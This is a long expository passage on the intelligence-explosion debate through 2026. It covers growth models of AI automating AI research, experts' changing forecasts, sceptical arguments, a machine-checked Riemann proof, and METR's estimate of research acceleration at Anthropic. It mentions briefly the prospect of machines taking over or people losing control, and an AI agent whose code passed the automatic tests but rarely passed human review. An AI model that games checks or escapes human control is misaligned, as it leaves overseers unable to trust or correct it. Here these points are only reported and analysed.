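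Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, computing and labour were strong substitutes, so a software explosion could continue with a fixed stock of chips. The other version accounted for the increasing computing power needed to run experiments at the scale of the newest models. In that version σ was close to zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

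The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments can stay small. Researchers can test thousands of ideas cheaply if methods that work on small models also work on large ones, but if only tests near full scale are informative, experiments become more expensive with each generation of models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on this mixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how much each achieves, which would be expensive but far more convincing than records of past spending. They add that a laboratory could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

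Tasks that machines can't do could hold research back in the same way. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens to growth when machines take over invention. According to New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), growth explodes in their model only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of the work, growth stays steady.

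This result depends on the human share of the work staying fixed, and that share could shrink. If people do a tenth of the work and machines do the rest instantly, research becomes ten times as fast, and if the human share then falls to a hundredth, it becomes a hundred times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of progress. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and it also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Whether an explosion occurs in such a model depends partly on how quickly that share shrinks. By design, the model excludes the computers needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether chips would become the bottleneck instead.

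### The calculations of 2026

Nine economists, with Cunningham of METR as lead author, tried to quantify the whole loop. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether AI progress, already rapid for five years, was about to accelerate. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time.

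In their main model, better methods produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of three *elasticities*, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up.

- The return to research effort is the ratio *r*, which they set at 1.
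- For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in training efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- They had almost no evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add.

If *r* is 1, the condition requires a gain of 0.065 points to raise research effort by 1%, so a full point would have to raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

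Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure from reports by Anthropic's engineers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clearly established benefit for engineers, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Engineers surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% required in the model. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

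They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, which strengthens their conclusion. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain to research as a whole, since labour is only one input. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first.

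The conclusion is more sensitive to *r* than this suggests. If *r* is 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then be enough, but 4% would not. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster than threefold a year and efficiency has not sped up to match, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

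Other estimates from the same months also imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but they differ on how much stronger it would have to be. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong, while the central figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply only about 1.7 times. If the loop's strength doubled every year, the smaller gap would close in less than a year and the larger one in two to three and a half years. Both estimates are therefore compatible with an acceleration before 2030, though neither predicts one.

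The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion less likely than many people in the industry do. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* shows that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress has required more resources. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but it shows only that *B* is above zero. Ideas also got harder to find in chips, where *r* was about 5.

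Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some methods also leave little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt would find a strength above 1 and might wrongly expect an explosion.

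But money could strengthen the loop again. If more capable AI earns more revenue, a company can buy more chips, which help produce better AI. This route is slower than improving software, and it can meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

An acceleration could also remain confined to tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming and mathematics. Improving AI software is partly such a task, so the loop could run without making AI much better at, say, managing a hospital. This is one reason economists' forecasts can seem absurdly low to people in AI companies. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) discusses a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which economic output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might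 become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes much of the disagreement to "weak links", the parts of production that automation doesn't speed up and that economists expect to hold back the rest.

The companies have many of the missing numbers. Nobody outside them knows what share of research spending goes to running AI systems that do research, or how much computing power it took to train most models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list figures that a company could publish without giving away its methods. The easiest of their suggestions is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

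## 2023 to 2026: researchers who changed their minds and those who did not

After ChatGPT, many researchers expected capable machines sooner, but the surveys found little change in their views of the intelligence explosion argument. In 2023, three prominent scientists explained why they had changed their minds, and their reasons also had more to do with timing than with that argument.

### The changes of mind in 2023

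Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Hinton's main reason was that digital networks seemed to him to learn better than brains. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and, by his estimate, the largest language models had about a trillion, yet the models contained far more factual knowledge than any person has. He therefore suspected that the algorithm that trains them is better than whatever the brain uses. Copies of a digital network can also pool what they learn. If ten thousand copies each train on different material, every copy can soon have what all the others learned,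 whereas people have to teach one another slowly, in words.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because a language model may need fewer connections than a brain but it needs much more data, as Ng had said of translation programs. Pooling is a firmer advantage, and it gives some support to Solomonoff's 1985 hunch that a large group of machine researchers would work together better than people do.

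Douglas Hofstadter had wanted computers to stay stupid, and in a 2023 interview he said it was traumatic to watch his core beliefs collapse. He had thought that a mind needs loops, in which activity feeds back on itself. A language model produces each word by passing signals through its network in one direction, and he could not see how anything like thought came out of that. He now feared that machines would soon eclipse humanity. He hated this conclusion, so wishful thinking can't explain his change of mind.

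In an August 2023 post on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had known of the arguments for years, partly from Stuart Russell's book, but had not taken them seriously enough. He explained that it is painful to think your life's work might do great harm, and that people lean towards beliefs that let them feel good about what they do. By then he had shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and twenty years.

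Bengio's account explains how a well-informed person could ignore a sound argument, but he could have felt the same discomfort about an unsound one, so the account is not evidence for his new view. It is a reason to trust the field's earlier confidence less, since some of the people who laughed with Etzioni in 2016 may have had the same motive for not looking closely.

All three men had changed their minds mainly about how soon machines could match people, which is Chalmers's first premise. None of their reasons has much bearing on whether each generation of machines would then design a much better one.

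In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date and did not mention an intelligence explosion, so people with very different expectations could sign it. LeCun did not sign. He thought it premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for a machine as clever as a dog. That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) put the "Godfathers of AI" among the "doomsayers", but that label does not fit LeCun, who usually shares the "Godfathers" title with Hinton and Bengio.

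### Laboratory staff and the joint paper of 2026

By 2026 some of the people building AI systems were publicly discussing an intelligence explosion. In July, laboratory employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Hinton and Bengio published a paper on an intelligence explosion with colleagues who included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Like the members of AAAI's 2009 panel, these authors had standing in the field, and some also knew the newest systems at first hand, so it is hard to dismiss the subject as a hobby of outsiders. However, staff at the leading laboratories are a self-selected group, because people who think the enterprise is hopeless seldom apply to work there.

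Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, had estimated that superintelligence was a year to eighteen months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

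Paul Christiano made the fullest case that month in three public lectures named after Hinton. He had helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. For years he had argued against Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world gradually, with the world economy doubling over four years before it ever doubled in one. In the lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he expected much faster progress within a year or two, as AI automated AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. He thought the chance of machines taking over would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

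Christiano's forecast relies heavily on the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a proof immediately and at almost no cost, but a new way of training AI may have to be tested on thousands of chips. His forecast is therefore most convincing if small, cheap experiments are a good guide to large systems. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates gave opposite results on this question.

Some forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had built *AI 2027* around the year they thought most likely for AI to automate coding. At the end of 2025 they moved that milestone into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. By November 2026 they again expected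 a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. They had just moved their dates five months closer because of METR's findings about Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Their willingness to announce the delay suggests they were not just trying to cause alarm. But their estimate moved out by years and back again within twelve months, so the latest date is also very uncertain.

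### The best case for continuing doubt

LeCun has given technical reasons for doubting that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. One is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his calculation, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from nearly all the text on the internet. Another is that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If a model has a small chance *e* of making an irrecoverable error with each word, the chance that an answer of *n* words avoids such an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand words and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand.

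LeCun's arithmetic is right, but he assumes that nobody catches a mistake. A system that can test each step and try again may produce very long, correct work. Claude's contribution to a 17-million-line proof that a computer could check is a clear example. LeCun's point still applies where no such check exists, as in planning a company's next ten years.

The point about the physical world has held up better, at least as an objection to human-level machine intelligence. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, since people do most AI research at a keyboard.

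Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on examples unlike those they trained on, and that they need to work with programs that follow explicit rules. He could fairly claim the Riemann proof as support for the second point, because Lean is such a program. He called the scenario in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In 2026 he did not rule out an eventual singularity. According to The Week, he doubted that later generations would give that name to any single moment, and he did not expect such a moment this decade.

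*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed sceptical case. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to take about as long to do so. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from people and institutions changing how they work, which is slower still. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

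They also doubt that more AI research necessarily brings more progress. The number of AI papers had been doubling about every two years, but it was unclear how much this had sped up the field. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and machines that learned from those researchers might do the same. This is a version of the argument that returns to research effort are falling, but it adds a cause that Thorstad's fishing pond analogy leaves out.

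The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Slow adoption is a poor objection to an intelligence explosion, because the self-improvement loop could run inside a single company that is eager to use its own product. The speed limits matter more, because if machines can improve at most tasks only by trying things out in the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a laboratory that automated all its programming would still have to wait for the results.

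The philosopher Williams counts Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the "responsible" sceptics. They admit that AI is improving rapidly, do not dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and do not assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine could never copy. Williams leans towards this position himself, but he thinks its best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, not about direction. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual.

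Someone who thinks the great changes will take thirty years instead of three still expects them within the working lives of today's students. Williams adds that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so sceptics must accept that the believers may also be right about speed, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

But forecasters deserve only limited credit for getting the direction right, because many different forecasts share it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to keep improving and to help with AI research. An intelligence explosion differs from what they expect in its speed and scale, which are the parts Williams doubts.

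A few critics reject the idea that AI is heading toward superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport does so in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the software, a claim that could be true even if she is wrong about superintelligence.

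### The claims that it has already happened

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both announced the singularity in the summer of 2026, a few weeks apart. Musk repeated the claim on 22 November, writing "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived" in reply to a joke by the commentator Liv Boeree that an old question about the zeros of a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. According to El Cronista (2026), he did not name the model or give specific evidence in the post, though the day before he had called the Riemann proof a feat of superintelligence.

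Marcus had complained in the summer that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. He was right about the main weakness, since a claim without a definition can survive any evidence. One can still test it against the meanings that other people have given the word:

- *Superintelligence.* Turner thinks AI is already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, but he calls its abilities "spiky" and says it still falls short in common sense. Since superintelligence has to extend to nearly every intellectual task, Musk's claim is false, or at least premature.
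- *Intelligence explosion.* AI now helps to build AI, so *k* is above zero. The economists' estimates of 2026 suggest that the loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they are very uncertain.
- *Event horizon.* Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where you pass the point of no return and everything still seems the same as before. If that is what Altman means, no ordinary observation could show that he is wrong, and none could show that he is right either.

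Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the first of these tests as well. They say people and machines don't share a single scale of intelligence, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. Chalmers addressed the same problem, and his answer still works, because one can ask about particular abilities that matter, such as designing AI.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the feeling that progress is now extraordinarily steep, which Altman and Musk could also cite, is very bad evidence for having reached a critical point. If something doubles every year, each year's gain is twice the previous year's and as large as everything achieved before it. People at any point on the curve will therefore see steep growth ahead of them and nearly flat growth behind.

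LeCun replied within hours about driverless cars. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot can match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. His reply refutes the claim that machines have overtaken people at everything, which is how Musk's post reads. The 20-hour figure is also relevant to how much machines could speed up AI research. A system that needs enormous amounts of practice can do well where practice is plentiful, as in mathematics. If AI research depends on a small number of very expensive experiments, a machine that learns slowly from each one will speed it up less.

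### The status of the Riemann proof

Mathematicians have verified the proof behind Musk's post about as firmly as they can verify anything by computer. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checking programs they used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. This answers the worry that a flaw in Lean itself let an error through.

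On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes how his group at the University of Waterloo compiled this version and ran it through six checkers, all of which accepted it. Both versions also prove a more general hypothesis about a larger family of functions.

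Human understanding lags well behind. Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses, and he currently relies on the Lean version for the parts he has not written up. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" but noted that nobody yet fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No journal had published a complete account for human readers by early December. A rival proof by a human mathematician runs to 940 pages, and its author admits it is far from ready, as Mowshowitz notes.

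The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem, and it sees no reason to hurry. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, it called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said it expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. Under its rules, a solution must be broadly accepted as well as correct.

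It is less clear how much of the proof was the machine's own work. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right place to try it, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. A specialist who had prepared for this problem since his student days therefore chose the direction, and the machine did things he could not have done. This shows superhuman ability at part of the job, but leaves open how well a machine would choose directions for itself, which would matter a great deal if machines were to take over AI research.

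Still, within about a week of the result, the probability on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz, who is no sceptic, called this an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

### Whether the reputational cost has reversed

In 2010, people at conferences rolled their eyes when Shane Legg and his co-founders talked about general AI. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist could put his name to a paper on an intelligence explosion, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board could lecture on machines overthrowing a government. Senior researchers and laboratory staff mostly no longer face ridicule for discussing such ideas.

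Some of the pressure now falls on sceptics. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, in which he denied having made personal attacks and listed his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable", and admitted that podcasters and debating societies hoping to host the debate had pestered him. This must be unpleasant for Pinker, but his job at Harvard does not depend on a blogger, and his reputation among psychologists is unlikely to suffer. The young researchers of 2016 risked more, because the people who disapproved of them also reviewed their papers and decided whether to hire them.

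The word "singularity" still attracts ridicule, especially from academics. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", and Marcus found the idea that AI had already passed Good's threshold "laughable". Researchers who discuss the underlying mechanism usually call it "recursive self-improvement", which distances them from Kurzweil.

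Much less is known about junior academics than about the laboratories and the people who give public lectures. A doctoral student's choice of subject is not publicly visible, and the surveys did not cover how defending either view would affect a student's career. Students' situation has probably improved, though this has little to do with tolerance. Conitzer observed in 2016 that the field rewards technical progress on established problems, and a student can now measure how much AI speeds up research and publish the result, whether or not her supervisor expects an intelligence explosion.

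### Financial interest, alarm and what a motive can show

Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and immediately asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. The company's shares began trading on the 19th and rose 17% above the offer price. Alpöge announced the proof on the 20th, writing that the timing was "horrible" and that there had been "a constraint to respect". He had a clear financial interest in being believed, but this has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, because people at Waterloo, MIT and elsewhere could check every step without trusting him.

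In the same note, Alpöge describes the result as a dawn across science of something far greater. That claim can't be checked like a proof, so readers who give it weight are relying partly on his judgement, and it matters that he works for Anthropic. In general, a motive is a reason to discount someone's testimony, but it has no bearing on whether their argument is sound. Crowcroft accuses the companies of wanting to keep the hype going, which is not evidence about whether they are right. He also argues that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, which shows that a loop of self-improvement can run for a very long time without exploding. A defender of the singularity thesis can answer that flint tools never helped people decide which tool to make next.

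How much to discount testimony depends on how likely the person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion. An executive has a 90% chance of predicting one if it is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the prediction attracts investors. Hearing his prediction raises your estimate only to about 14%. A researcher who stands to lose by predicting one has a 30% chance of doing so if it is coming and a 3% chance if it isn't. Hearing her prediction raises your estimate to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Hinton's resignation from Google impressed people more than another confident interview with an executive.

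Actions that require a sacrifice deserve more attention than warnings. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in a November essay that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed but pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or ask the government to intervene.

It is often hard to tell which view a person's interests favour. Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which might incline him to reassure people, but he also leads the Alignment Research Center, whose work on controlling AI seems more valuable the more people worry. On the sceptical side, LeCun left Meta and founded a company to build AI on different principles, so he gains if investors conclude that language models are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public career on criticising deep learning.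 Jensen Huang sells chips across the industry and would lose money if AI development paused. A critic who wants a particular conclusion can find a motive for discounting almost anyone, which is a good reason to discount both sides equally or to look at the arguments instead.

*The Business Times* suggests that the alarmed experts may be spectacularly wrong, may be exaggerating for attention or funding, or may be right. The last two can both be true, since people can exaggerate a real danger. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, said he was very worried that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months. If it takes ten years, he will still have been right about the loss of control, which matters more than the date.

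Public alarm adds little independent evidence. After Wang's post, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and cited Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Sanders may be right about the policy, because even an improbable danger can justify precautions. But people who are worried because Hinton is, or calm because LeCun is, add no evidence beyond that expert's opinion. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same work and have watched the same systems improve, yet they disagree, so anyone who cannot judge their reasons can learn little from their authority.

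## 2025 and 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about where AI is heading, but people can now test one step in Good's argument by measuring whether AI systems make AI improve faster, instead of relying on expert opinion. Good never saw a machine that could help design another, but by 2026 staff at the leading laboratories used such systems every day. Someone with access to a laboratory's records could therefore compare the pace of progress before and after these systems arrived. The comparison requires a measure of AI's capability, a fair estimate of the earlier pace, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra people, money and chips.

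### How long a task a model can finish

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to its results and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

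Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months up to o1 and about every three and a half months after it.

That acceleration may have had a cause that can't be repeated. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold on METR's original estimate, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it took up a tiny part of their computing budgets. If it starts at 1% of the budget, a company can multiply it by fifty by moving computing power from other uses. Once it takes up half, it can't grow much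 faster than the budget.

The time horizon is also hard to measure for the newest models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to get around this limit by converting the model's score on a different measure into a horizon, and got 87 hours, or 2.86 doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6. The conversion assumes that the two measures still move together beyond the range where anyone has checked.

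A long horizon on test tasks can also overstate how useful a model is. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. The trend itself seems fairly general, since an analysis listed in METR's *Featured Research* found broadly similar rates of improvement on nine benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, robotics and self-driving.

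### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which economists used in their growth models, combines its tests by a method from educational testing. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit all the results. Even if two models were run on different tests, the index can compare them through other models that were run on both tests.

In those growth models, exponential progress in training efficiency appears as a straight line on the index. Doubling the pace means gaining twice as many points a year, not making a model twice as good. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper.

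Epoch AI compared growth curves for four measures of capability, including its own index and METR's time horizon. Progress on three of them sped up around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

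The 2024 acceleration came before AI was doing much AI research. People found a better way to train models, and several curves became steeper. A steeper curve alone therefore doesn't show that AI is improving itself.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate while each of its parts grows at a steady one. Benjamin Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the combined rate rose largely because Anthropic accounted for a growing share of the total. A chart of the best available model could show a similar acceleration if a company whose models had always improved faster took the lead.

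### What the companies count

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount merged per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

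Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But under several standard economic models, he found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This result depends on the assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's caveat puts in doubt. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

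Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Todd's extrapolation of this trend has Claude leading most of the research by the middle of 2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, and the share must level off at or below 100%. If companies automate the easiest work first, automating the last quarter of the work will take longer than automating the first.

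Staff surveys give the largest numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. METR's later data suggested that newer tools did speed up work, but the data were weak, partly because the keenest users were unwilling to work without AI. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence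 because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and loaded, and people have difficulty judging their own speed. Even if everyone at a company worked 12 times as fast, the company's research might speed up by less, because staff would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training methods, computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests. METR took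 no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, called AECI. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, mostly internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. METR included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

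Anthropic's newer pace of progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times its older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer pace, the company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% figure is taken literally, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

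The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure, because ruling out training compute still leaves other possible causes, such as more staff, more computing power for experiments, or a good idea that someone would have had anyway. METR saw data on several of these causes, but the public can't see how it weighed them.

People still directed the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR therefore measured a research team with very good tools, which is some way short of Good's machine that designs its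 own successor.

### How firm the figure is

The estimate varies a good deal with the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the results of the alternative calculations.

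| Way of estimating | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation, with the newest internal models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the later jump was smaller than it looks and the estimate for Anthropic should be lower. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make its progress harder to compare with theirs.

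The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace were a quarter faster than the baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The unreleased models strongly affect how the data look. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. In the spring, Todd had thought that one such model was too little evidence to draw a conclusion from, especially if it came from an increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't sustain. The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible, but nobody outside the company can test them.

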